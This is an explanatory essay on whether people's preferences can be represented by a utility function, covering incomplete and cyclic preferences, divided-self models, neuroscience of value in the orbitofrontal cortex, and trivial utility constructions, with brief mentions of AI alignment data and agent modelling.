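| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that one is better | Several functions fit, and none is definitely the right one |

### Several functions that must agree

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann dropped completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options, from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He thought that, like the other axioms, it was inaccurate as a description of people, but that unlike them it was also hard to accept as a requirement of rationality. He showed that, under suitable conditions, some utility function still agrees with every preference the person has. But this function also ranks the pairs that the person can't rank, so you can't tell from the function which pairs those are.

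Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of functions. If a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every u in U

If some functions in the set U give p the higher expected utility and others give q the higher expected utility, the person has no ranking of the two. When U contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility.

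Suppose two functions represent the person choosing a career:

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 3 |
| Improved law | 7 | 4 |
| Music | 4 | 8 |

Improved law scores higher than law on both functions, so the person prefers improved law. But music scores lower than both legal careers on u₁ and higher than both on u₂, so the person can't rank it against either. This is the pattern in Raz's example. A large enough improvement would still make the person prefer the legal career to music. For example, a legal career that scored 11 on u₁ and 9 on u₂ would beat music on both.

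We could combine the two functions by averaging them, and any average would rank improved law above law. But the ranking of music would depend on the weights. With equal weights, music scores 6 and improved law 5.5. With a weight of 0.7 on u₁, music scores 5.2 and improved law 6.1. If nothing in the person's values determines the weights, the average includes a ranking of music that the person doesn't hold.

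The person can still choose sensibly, even though the set of functions ranks two options only when all the functions agree. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. If all three careers are available, none meets the first standard. The improved legal career and the music career both meet the second, so only the original legal career is ruled out.

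If we make this person choose between two careers at a time, they might choose law over music one day and music over improved law the next. They also prefer improved law to law, so their choices form a cycle even though their preferences don't. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forced comparisons can therefore make a fully rational person look irrational. It makes this criticism of the data used to align AI systems with human values.

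### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

Experimenters have to let people do something other than choose if they want to detect incomplete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl did this in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), using a version of the small-improvement argument. Their earlier working paper, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015), describes the design. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. One urn held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other held a known mix, which went from all red to all black over 21 questions, five balls at a time. In each question, participants could choose an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for them.

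Someone who is truly indifferent when the known urn offers a 45 percent chance should prefer it at 50 percent. Standard theories that assume complete preferences therefore predict that a person will pick the "indifferent" option at most once. About half of the participants picked it repeatedly. Hardly anyone did when the researchers replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, which suggests that the repeated choices weren't due to carelessness.

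Some people might prefer to leave the choice to chance even if their preferences are complete. A second experiment tested this. About half of the people who showed the pattern behaved as incomplete preferences predict, about a third behaved as a preference for randomising predicts, and the rest fitted both explanations. If those shares apply to the first experiment, incomplete preferences alone explain the behaviour of roughly a quarter of its participants.

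In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked more directly, giving 639 people 50 pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it wasn't a verb and $2 if it was. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them equally, or say that they didn't know. The researchers used the rankings to estimate each person's tastes, and sometimes paid people according to what these estimates implied about other gambles. "Don't know" answers didn't enter the estimate, so people had a reason to choose that answer when they were unsure.

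Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but such answers made up only about 3 percent of comparisons. People seemed to distinguish not knowing from being indifferent. When the two gambles were identical, 93 percent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. People tended to report indifference when the gambles were similar and to answer "don't know" when they were far apart.

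Uncertainty about the odds did little to explain the "don't know" answers. Among people unsure how likely a verb was, 43 percent answered "don't know" at least once, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure and 37 percent in a separate experiment that stated the probabilities. So these answers seem to come mainly from people's attitudes to risk. In another version with missing information and deliberately complicated payoffs, the share rose to 76 percent.

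Nielsen and Rigotti also had the same people choose between the gambles without the "same" and "don't know" options. People reversed 14 percent of the strict preferences they had stated in the other format. Nielsen and Rigotti counted these reversals as hidden gaps in people's preferences, and so estimated that up to 98 percent of people had incomplete preferences. That estimate is too high, because random reversals would produce a similar figure. If a person has 45 strict preferences and a 7 percent chance of reversing each, they have about a 96 percent chance of at least one reversal. Reversals were most common on the questions where other people said they didn't know, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83. Hidden gaps could explain this, but so could mistakes, which are more common on hard questions. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two.

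Estimates of how many people are unsure of their preferences vary widely with the method. Nielsen and Rigotti cite an early study in which about 10 percent of people showed indecision and a later one in which 87 percent were sometimes unsure. They also report an experiment by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues in which 35 percent of people paid a small cost to postpone choosing a headset. They report that choices were more coherent when people could postpone than when they had to choose immediately.

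For familiar goods, a complete ranking that allows ties can fit people's choices fairly well. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people picked one or more pairs of gift cards from each of 50 menus. For 100 of them, a complete and transitive ranking fit at least 35 of the 50 choices, and most of these rankings included ties. No simulated random chooser's choices fit a ranking that well. But participants had no separate way to report that they couldn't compare two options, so someone who picked both for that reason would look indifferent.

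These experiments show that some people have gaps even in simple choices about money, though usually only a few. Gaps are probably more common in choices like Raz's, where the options differ in many more ways than two payoffs do.

### Values that people won't trade

A person can also refuse to trade one value for any amount of another because they rank the first higher. Philosophers call this trumping. Chang gives the example of someone who thinks that no amount of chocolate is worth losing the use of even a little finger. Unlike incomparability, trumping makes choices easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2001 experiment by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas, in which people found it easiest to choose between money and things that money can't properly buy, such as friendship. They seemed to follow a rule instead of weighing the two.

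The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred if a community treats it as beyond comparison with ordinary goods such as money. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay to save a boy's life or spend the money on other hospital needs. They judged him more harshly if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. When he instead had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking a long time. The participants seemed to object to weighing a life against money at all.

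People who disapprove of a trade-off may still make it. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people who called a value absolute would often accept exceptions when the harm was small or unlikely. Chang similarly describes an emergency doctor who could save more lives by working 20 hours a day but works 16 and sometimes spends her free time on good meals. Few people would say she has misjudged the value of life. They may think a life outweighs any amount of good food when the two compete directly, without thinking that saving lives should take priority in every decision.

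Some people might still rank two values in a strict lexical order, always preferring the option with more of the higher value and using the lower one only to break ties. This ordering is complete and transitive, but if both values vary continuously, no real-valued utility function can represent it.

To see why, let x be the amount of the higher value and y the amount of the lower, each anywhere from 0 to 1, and suppose a utility function u exists. For every x, u(x, 1) must be greater than u(x, 0), so there is an interval between the two numbers. For any larger amount x′, the person prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1), so the interval for x′ lies entirely above the interval for x. Each interval contains a fraction, and since the intervals don't overlap, each contains a different one. But fractions can be arranged in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved that the possible values of x can't. There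 are too few fractions for all the intervals, so u can't exist.

The problem disappears if the higher value comes in whole units. If someone cares first about the number of lives saved, n, and then about money, m, the function

u = n + m / (1 + m)

represents their ranking, because the part that depends on money never reaches 1. Two lives and a billion dollars score less than three lives and nothing.

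Even this function fails when there is risk. Saving one life for certain and getting no money has a utility of 1. Accepting a 40 percent chance of losing that life in return for $1 has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1. Someone who maximised the function's expected value would take the dollar, although they supposedly cared about money only when the number of lives saved was equal. Changing the function could make the acceptable risk much smaller, but not zero, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom rules out absolute priority. Representing the values of a person who refused every such risk would require two separate numbers, one for lives and one for money.

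### Judgments that form a circle

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin give a different argument that some considered judgments of value can't be combined into one ranking. A series of twenty pains illustrates the argument. The first is excruciating and lasts a year. Each later pain is slightly less intense but lasts twice as long, so the twentieth is a mild ache that lasts more than 500,000 years. Most people judge each pain to be worse than the one before, because doubling the duration matters more than a slight drop in intensity. But they also judge the mild ache, however long it lasts, to be better than a year of agony. These judgments form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them all.

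The cause resembles the rule Tversky suspected people used to choose between gambles. People compare pains by duration when the intensities are similar, and by intensity when they differ greatly. The rule was probably a shortcut for Tversky's participants, but Rachels and Temkin think careful judgments about pain can follow the same pattern.

One reply is that half a million years of mild ache really is worse than the agony, and that we fail to see this because nobody can imagine so long a time. Alex Voorhoeve has argued that the judgments come from mental shortcuts, such as ignoring small differences between similar options, and that we shouldn't trust them in such unusual cases. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether we are wrong about the ache and the agony or about the small steps between them.

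One can also reject one of those steps. Suppose the first pain has an intensity of 20 and the last an intensity of 1, and that a pain of intensity i lasting t years does i × t / (t + 1) units of harm. The year of agony scores 10 and the mild ache about 1, as most people would expect. But the fourth pain, which lasts eight years at intensity 17, scores 15.11, and the fifth, which lasts sixteen years at intensity 16, scores 15.06. So the function ranks sixteen years of severe pain as slightly better than eight years of pain that is barely more severe. Under other functions, this kind of ranking could occur at a different step, but it must occur at least once under any function that ranks the mild ache as better than the agony.

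In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield prefers to keep transitivity and accept incomparability. He is responding to Temkin's view that an outcome's value depends partly on what we compare it with. If we could rank all outcomes completely and transitively, we could give each one a fixed number that served as its value, which would make Temkin's view much harder to defend. Handfield therefore thinks that anyone who holds this view must probably accept either gaps in the ranking or cycles. For the twenty pains, a gap would mean that somewhere in the middle, neither of two neighbouring pains is worse, which is easier to accept than the claim that the longer one is better.

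Philosophers already widely accept that some values are incomparable, which leaves gaps in a ranking, and Handfield argues that gaps are easier to defend against money pumps than cycles are. Gaps also cause fewer problems for choice. If a ranking has gaps but no cycles, at least one available option is not worse than any other. In a cycle of twenty pains, every pain is worse than some other, so a person who had to choose one would have a reason to reject any of them.

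## Is a person one valuer or several?

Preferences can also form a circle when each of a person's motives gives a perfectly orderly ranking. Suppose someone choosing between three jobs cares about pay, interesting work and free time:

| Motive | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A | B | C |
| Interest | B | C | A |
| Free time | C | A | B |

Job A beats B on pay and free time, B beats C on pay and interest, and C beats A on interest and free time. Someone who prefers whichever of two jobs is better on more counts therefore has circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. This person holds all three rankings at once, while the adviser who kept changing meeting places held the same three on different days.

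In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth in the same pattern as the jobs. Seventeen students gave circular answers, all in the direction that counting attributes predicts. May asked about each pair only once, so some answers could have been slips, but random slips should have produced some circles in the other direction.

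Counting is only one way to combine motives. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method has a flaw if it uses only rankings. He was writing about voters, but his theorem also applies to motives. It covers any rule that turns every possible set of rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If one option ranks above another on every motive, the person prefers it.
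- The person's ranking of two options depends only on how those two rank on each motive.
- No single motive settles every comparison regardless of the others.

A person could give up the last condition by always taking the best-paid job, or the second by giving each job points for its rank on each motive. Suppose job A is better than job B on two motives and worse on the third. With one point for each win, A beats B by 2 to 1. Now add jobs C and D, which are worse than B on every motive but better than A on the third. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, A gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 and B gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. B overtakes A because of two jobs the person would never take, much as a decoy can change which hotel a traveller books.

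### Fixed weights and bargains

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if the person can also compare the strengths of their motives. They can then score each job on each motive, multiply the scores by fixed weights and add them up:

V(x) = w₁·u₁(x) + w₂·u₂(x) + w₃·u₃(x)

Suppose the scores for pay, interest and free time are 10, 0 and 6 for job A, 6, 10 and 0 for B, and 0, 6 and 10 for C. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A gets 6.2, B gets 6.0 and C gets 3.8. Each job now has a single total, so the preferences no longer form a circle. But the weights have to stay the same whatever the person's mood and however we ask the question. Moving 0.1 of weight from pay to interest gives A 5.2 and B 6.4, which reverses their order.

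The scores also need a common unit, so that a step from 6 to 10 means the same for pay as for free time. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave conditions under which the overall utility must be a weighted sum. The conditions are that each motive's ranking of gambles and the person's overall ranking satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the person is indifferent between two gambles whenever the gambles tie on every motive. This assumes that the person's overall preferences are already coherent, so it doesn't explain how a conflicted person could become coherent.

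Bargaining avoids the need for a common unit. A comment on *Humans don't generally have utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a committee of perfectly rational members will sometimes decide irrationally if it votes or draws lots for a chairman. The commenter suggests that the members could instead use a method the mathematician John Nash proposed. It chooses the option with the highest product of gains over a fallback, the outcome if they fail to agree:

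(u₁(x) − d₁) · (u₂(x) − d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the fallback's scores. Doubling every score for one motive, including the fallback's, doubles every product, so the units don't matter.

The choice does depend on the fallback, however. Suppose job A scores 8 for pay and 2 for interest, and job B scores 5 and 4. For an unemployed person whose fallback scores 0 on both, the product of the gains is 16 for A and 20 for B, so they take B. For someone whose present job scores 4 for pay and 0 for interest, the product is 8 for A and 4 for B, so they take A. A single utility function over jobs can't represent the bargain unless the fallback stays fixed.

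Even then, the result isn't an expected utility function. With a fallback of zero, a job scoring 10 and 0 and a job scoring 0 and 10 each have a product of 0. But a coin toss between them has average scores of 5 and 5, and a product of 25. The person would prefer the coin toss to either job, which violates independence.

### Planners, doers and future selves

Models of a divided self usually separate a person's short-term and long-term interests, because economists designed them to explain changed plans and precommitment.

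Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's 1981 model divides a person into a "planner", who cares about the whole of life, and a series of "doers", who each care only about the present. They compared this to a firm whose owner manages employees with different aims. The planner can make spending less pleasant for the doer, for instance through guilt, or limit what the doer can spend. The model predicts that compulsory pension contributions will raise a person's total saving, because the person won't cut other saving by the full amount. Consistent with this, Raj Chetty and his colleagues found in 2014, using Danish records, that about 80 percent of an increase in employers' contributions became extra saving. But they attributed this to people not adjusting their other saving, which can happen without a conflict between a planner and a doer.

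In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 dual-self model, a patient long-run self shares the short-run selves' tastes but also cares about the future. The long-run self can change what a short-run self does, but this self-control lowers the person's utility by an amount that depends on how much immediate pleasure they give up. Suppose it lowers utility by 0.3 for every unit of pleasure given up. If the person can have 100 units today or 120 next week, waiting is worth 120 − 30 = 90, so they take the 100. If they could lock in the 120 well in advance, they would have no immediate temptation to resist, and would give up as much as 20 units to do so.

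If each unit of self-control becomes harder as a person exerts more of it, the model also predicts that mental effort will make people more impulsive. In an experiment that Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin published in 1999, people chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad while remembering a number. Of those remembering seven digits, 63 percent chose cake, compared with 41 percent of those remembering two.

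Despite its name, the dual-self model gives the person a single objective: the long-run self's utility minus a penalty for exercising self-control. Like Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, it makes choices coherent by counting resistance to temptation as part of the outcome.

In George Ainslie's account, a person's present self bargains with their future selves, without a permanent planner, and each self treats the current choice as a precedent. If I smoke today, I have more reason to expect that I'll smoke tomorrow. Take the present-biased person from earlier, for whom 120 next week is worth 84 today. If they consider the choice alone, they take 100 today. But suppose they believe that whatever they choose now, they will also choose in each of the next two weeks. Taking the money early each time is then worth 100 + 70 + 70 = 240 to them, and waiting each time is worth 3 × 84 = 252, so they wait.

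Ainslie's theory predicts that people will find clear rules, such as never smoking, easier to keep than vague ones, and that they will look for exceptions that don't set a precedent, such as birthdays. It also predicts that one lapse can end a long period of restraint. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found in 2001 that students waited for larger rewards more often when they linked a choice to similar future ones. This supports Ainslie's calculation that grouping choices favours waiting, though not necessarily his idea of bargaining selves. On his account, the person's preferences stay in conflict, and their behaviour is consistent only while the bargain holds.

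### A committee in which everyone has a veto

In 2019 the researcher John Wentworth argued on LessWrong that a person might be like a committee that acts only when nobody objects. Suppose one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and another wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other topping. The first member vetoes swapping a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and the second vetoes the reverse. The committee therefore keeps whichever pizza it has, whereas an indifferent committee would be willing to swap back and forth for free.

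Majority voting can give a committee cyclic preferences, while a unanimity rule leaves it with no preference between options that its members rank differently. Under unanimity, no series of trades can bring the committee back to its starting point at a loss, because some member would have to accept a trade that made them worse off. Wentworth argued that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options match those of some committee of this kind. The mathematics is the same as for several utility functions that must all agree, except that the committee also keeps what it has when its members disagree. This rule fits the behavior of Knetsch's students, most of whom kept the mug or chocolate bar they had received.

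Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that the members of such a committee can do better by agreeing to give up some of their vetoes. In its example, John and David share a pizza and receive a few random offers to swap it. They value three of the toppings like this:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they agree that each will sometimes give up his veto. If they set the two probabilities correctly, they will get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni in some cases where they would have had mushroom, so both are better off on average. If they give up their vetoes entirely, they have a complete ranking with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom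 last.

The argument works only if John and David agree about which offers are likely, and keep the deal when it goes against one of them. The post acknowledges the problem with the first condition, and also that the members plan ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade. To meet the second condition, a person would need something like Ainslie's rules, which often fail. The argument also shows only that a person could gain by acquiring a utility function, not that they already have one, and different bargains could lead to different functions. A preference for keeping what one has doesn't prove that there are several valuers inside either, since a person who lacks information may behave the same way.

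### Neurons that track the value of juice

Neuroscientists have looked in the brain for a single scale that could settle such conflicts. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. They inferred the value of each juice from the monkeys' choices. For example, if a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple, one drop of grape is worth three of apple.

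*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three kinds of cell found in the recordings. Some tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some the value of the juice the monkey chose, and some only which juice it chose. The responses didn't depend on which side of the screen the juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes.

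A second study found that cells tracking the value of one juice did so regardless of which other juice was offered. Choices that follow such values must be transitive, because anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be giving at least one option a different value depending on the alternative. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also cite a study in which people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made more intransitive choices between foods than similar people without damage.

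A cell's firing rate for a given value depends on the range of values on offer. If the cell uses its whole firing range for whatever values are available, a rate halfway up might mean two drops when the most on offer is four, but five when the most is ten. Comparing the raw rates would bias choices. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of values didn't change the monkeys' preferences, so the brain must correct for the difference.

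Some experiments have also tested whether this activity affects choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the region in monkeys disrupted the comparison of values without altering the values themselves. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off part of the region, which made the mice's choices more variable and the relative values of the juices erratic.

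But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that switching off the medial part, which is nearer the middle of the brain, didn't affect rats' choices. These results don't necessarily conflict, since damage to the central part disrupts value-based choices in monkeys but damage to the medial part doesn't. In people, however, brain scans often show value-related activity nearer the middle, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai say the reason for this difference is unclear.

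In 2012 Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed human brain-imaging studies and argued for a common neural currency, meaning a single scale on which the brain compares different kinds of reward. *The root of all value* (2014), a blog post about their review, quotes their condition for showing this, which is that equally desirable rewards should produce equal activity. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes a study that comes close to meeting this condition, in which activity in one brain area tracked the rate at which people traded money for looking at attractive faces. But a scan averages the activity of many neurons, so equal activity could still come from separate groups of cells for different rewards.

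### Could the brain choose without storing values?

The most detailed criticism comes from Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but doubt that it usually does. Attention, surprise and planned movements also vary with how much an animal wants something, so brain activity that rises with value may reflect one of these instead. When an experiment offers only a few juices, cells that merely identify each juice could also appear to track its value by chance.

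In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, but strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as evidence that the cells signal the result of a comparison. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute it to the cells adjusting to the range of rewards on offer.

Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test. If neurons represent value on one scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml, even if the animal has never seen that combination. They knew of no experiment that had tried this.

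Their alternative is that the brain learns what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that strengthens successful actions and weakens the others could end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes one of the best actions, so its choices fit a utility function as long as all four are available. But it has lost the information that 2 drops are better than 1, so it would have no basis for choosing between the two worst actions.

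New pairings can therefore distinguish between the two theories. Hayden and Niv describe a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, in which people learned which of two options was more likely to win a reward and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When they later chose between the worse option from the reward pair and the better option from the punishment pair, they tended to choose the one from the punishment pair. That makes sense if they had learned which option to pick in each pair, but not if they had stored the options' absolute values. But a brain that stores values relative to the range in each pair could make the same mistake, so some kinds of stored values remain possible.

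Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that such a learner still needs a common scale while it is learning. It must add up rewards as different as food and safety to determine which actions to strengthen. This is a good reply to the claim that the brain could do without value altogether, but it leaves open Hayden and Niv's main point, that the brain may not assign values to the options when it chooses.

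### Habits and goals

Even if the brain uses values, it may assign more than one to the same option. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed choices, which depend on what a person expects to happen and how much they want it now, from habits, which depend on what worked before. An animal acting from habit may keep pressing a lever for food after it has eaten its fill.

*Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values* (Jones, Esber and colleagues, 2012) reports evidence for this division in rats. The rats first learned that one signal came before another, and then that the second came before food. Normally they would then expect food after the first signal too, although the two had never occurred together. When the researchers switched off the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats no longer made this inference, but they still responded to the signal that had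 directly preceded food. This region therefore seems to be needed for using values worked out on the spot, but not for using values stored from experience.

Researchers have struggled to create strong habits in human experiments. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported five failed attempts to create them through extra training. A year later, Robert Hardwick and his colleagues had people practise pressing particular keys in response to symbols, then changed which key was correct. People often pressed the old key when they had to respond very quickly, but the new one when they had slightly longer, because they had formed a habit but usually had time to override it.

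When two systems favour different options, the brain has to settle the conflict. Sripada imagines one system that values option A at 12 and B at 4, and another that favours B without assigning values. The two outputs aren't comparable, but the brain could still estimate which system is more worth following, given each system's past accuracy, speed and effort. Experiments by Wouter Kool and his colleagues support this idea. People relied more on goal-directed planning when the rewards were larger, but only in tasks where planning improved their results.

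This would be a sensible way to save effort, but it could still lead a person to rank things differently when hurried than when they have time to think. One utility function could represent both rankings only if the outcomes included the time and effort of deciding.

### Is a common scale a utility function?

If the brain puts every available option on one scale and picks the highest, the options have a complete and transitive ranking at that moment. But that ranking may change with the set of options, the wording of the question or the kind of answer the person is asked to give.

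*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* treats context effects as evidence against a common currency, because a single currency should fix the rate at which a person trades one attribute for another. Sripada answers that this argument confuses a mechanism with a representation of preferences. In decision field theory, for example, advantages add up on one scale, but the total depends on what the person attends to.

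In Sripada's example, job candidate A has a better personality, candidate B has a better work ethic, and the two are equally popular. A third candidate almost identical to A then takes about half of A's support, which makes B about twice as popular as A even though the scale hasn't changed. A mixture of two fixed rankings could produce the same numbers, so this case is weak evidence of instability. The reversals between choosing and pricing are harder to explain this way.

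The best neural evidence for stability comes from monkeys choosing between juices after long training, and even those values depend on the animal's state. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* recounts that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond less to the smell of a juice once an animal has drunk its fill of it. A utility function can accommodate this by treating juice when thirsty and juice when full as different outcomes. Treating a bet as a different outcome because someone asked for its price is much harder to justify. A common scale at the moment of choice would therefore not by itself give a person a stable utility function.

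## Can a complicated enough utility function describe any behaviour?

If juice when thirsty and juice when full can count as different outcomes, then whenever a person seems to rank options inconsistently, we can count the same option in different circumstances as different outcomes too. Some people conclude that everyone has a utility function, perhaps a very complicated one. Whether this tells us anything about people depends on which differences between outcomes we allow.

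### Functions that fit everything

The quickest way to fit a utility function to any behaviour is to give every outcome the same utility. Someone who is indifferent between all options can choose any of them, so no choice conflicts with the function. Another way is to give a utility of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything they could have done instead. The person then picks the option with the highest utility, however they behave.

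Commenters on *Humans don't generally have utility functions* discussed both constructions. One claimed that a utility function can closely model any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce. Another replied that this is true only if we use one of these two "tricks", and that the second attaches payoffs to actions instead of outcomes. The first answered that people are allowed to care about their own actions.

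People do sometimes care about their actions, not just about outcomes. Some people refuse to lie even when lying would help, and the critic accepted that modelling them requires payoffs on actions. Knowing that someone cares about not lying lets us predict some of what they will do tomorrow, because it applies to thousands of choices. A payoff for "whatever this person did at noon on Tuesday" doesn't help us predict anything, because it applies only to a choice that has already happened.

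Daniel Dewey, who was studying how to give goals to artificial agents, pointed out in 2011 that anyone can rewrite any agent as a utility maximiser in this way. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, made a similar point in 2018 using utilities over whole histories. For a history h and an action a, his function is

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

Over 100 choices, the agent's actual behaviour earns 100 points and any other behaviour earns fewer. An agent that could survive longer by departing from its usual behaviour once might earn more points that way, so the function must also give 0 for every step after the first departure. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates Shah's point with a creature that only twitches, and the construction works equally well for a stone.

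Such a function predicts nothing, because we have to know what the agent would do in every situation before we can write it down. The function only assigns a 1 to those actions.

### Complicated tastes or extra outcomes

A utility function can be complicated because a person has unusual tastes over a fixed list of outcomes, or because we have made the list longer. Suppose we fix the list at ten holidays and ask someone to choose between them two at a time, which takes 45 questions. There are about 35 trillion possible sets of answers, and only about 3.6 million of them, roughly one in ten million, fit a ranking without ties. So the claim that this person has a utility function over the ten holidays rules out almost every possible set of answers, however odd their tastes.

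It also lets us make predictions. If the first 44 answers fit a ranking, we can predict the last one unless it compares two holidays that are next to each other in the ranking. Only 9 of the 45 pairs are neighbours, so we can predict the last answer for the other 36.

Suppose we describe the outcomes more finely, so that Bangkok chosen over Cardiff and Bangkok chosen over Amsterdam count as different outcomes. Each question then concerns two outcomes that appear in no other question. We can give 1 to every holiday the person chose and 0 to every holiday they rejected, and this fits all 35 trillion sets of answers. But knowing 44 of the answers doesn't help us predict the last one. The function only lists the 45 answers, whereas a ranking of the ten holidays summarises them in ten numbers.

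So the function fits because the list is longer, not because the person's tastes are complex. But some additions to the list are reasonable, because people do care about differences that a short description leaves out.

### The last apple

In a well-known example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or have nothing, and she politely has nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. If the outcomes are just "apple" and "nothing", no utility function fits both choices, because "nothing" would need a higher utility than "apple" in the first case and a lower one in the second.

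The conflict disappears if we distinguish taking the last apple from taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else. The guest likes taking an apple and leaving one best, then having nothing, then taking the last apple, so utilities of 2, 1 and 0 represent her preferences. Unlike a function that gives 1 to whatever she does, these utilities let us predict other choices. We would expect her to refuse the last pear too, and to take the last apple when she is at home alone.

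Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued more generally that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. An observer who knew nothing about table manners couldn't tell whether the guest was being polite or was confused.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the simple outcomes and add the norm separately. They represent a norm as a list of forbidden choices, each pairing a set of options with an item that nobody may take from it. The guest's norm forbids taking the apple when the only options are one apple and nothing. Her choices count as rational if some preference relation ranks what she takes at least as high as everything else the norm permits. She can therefore prefer apples to nothing throughout and still take nothing when there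 is only one apple, because that is the only option the norm permits.

Bossert and Suzumura place almost no limits on what a norm can forbid, and say that this makes their approach very general. It also makes the trivial construction possible again. If we invent a norm that forbids everything except what the person took, any behaviour counts as rational, even for someone indifferent between all the options. They say they don't endorse every norm one could write down. Their theory becomes testable once we know the norm from another source, such as a book on etiquette or the behaviour of other guests.

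Another of Sen's examples can be explained without a norm. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Suppose tea in an ordinary house has a utility of 10, staying at home 6, and tea in a house where people take cocaine 2. If the guest thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the house is an ordinary one, accepting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so they go. The offer of cocaine changes the guest's beliefs but leaves their utilities the same. Once offered cocaine, the guest knows that people take it there, so tea has a utility of only 2 and they stay at home.

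### Disappointment and the Allais paradox

Defenders of expected utility can treat the Allais paradox in the same way as the last apple, by counting disappointment as part of the outcome. Suppose winning nothing is worse by d for someone who has turned down a sure $1 million, on a scale where nothing is 0, $1 million is 1 and $5 million is 1.2. The sure million is worth 1. The gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing is worth

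0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 − 0.01 × d = 1.01 − 0.01d

The person takes the sure million if d is greater than 1. The second problem has no sure million to turn down, so an 11 percent chance of $1 million is worth 0.11 and a 10 percent chance of $5 million is worth 0.12. The person therefore takes the chance of $5 million. These are the two choices Allais had in mind, and they are now consistent with expected utility.

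This explanation is less convincing because d has to be so large. The disappointment must outweigh the whole difference in utility between $1 million and nothing. If $5 million were twice as good as $1 million, d would have to be more than 9. Some people might feel that strongly about throwing away a fortune, but that is a substantial psychological claim.

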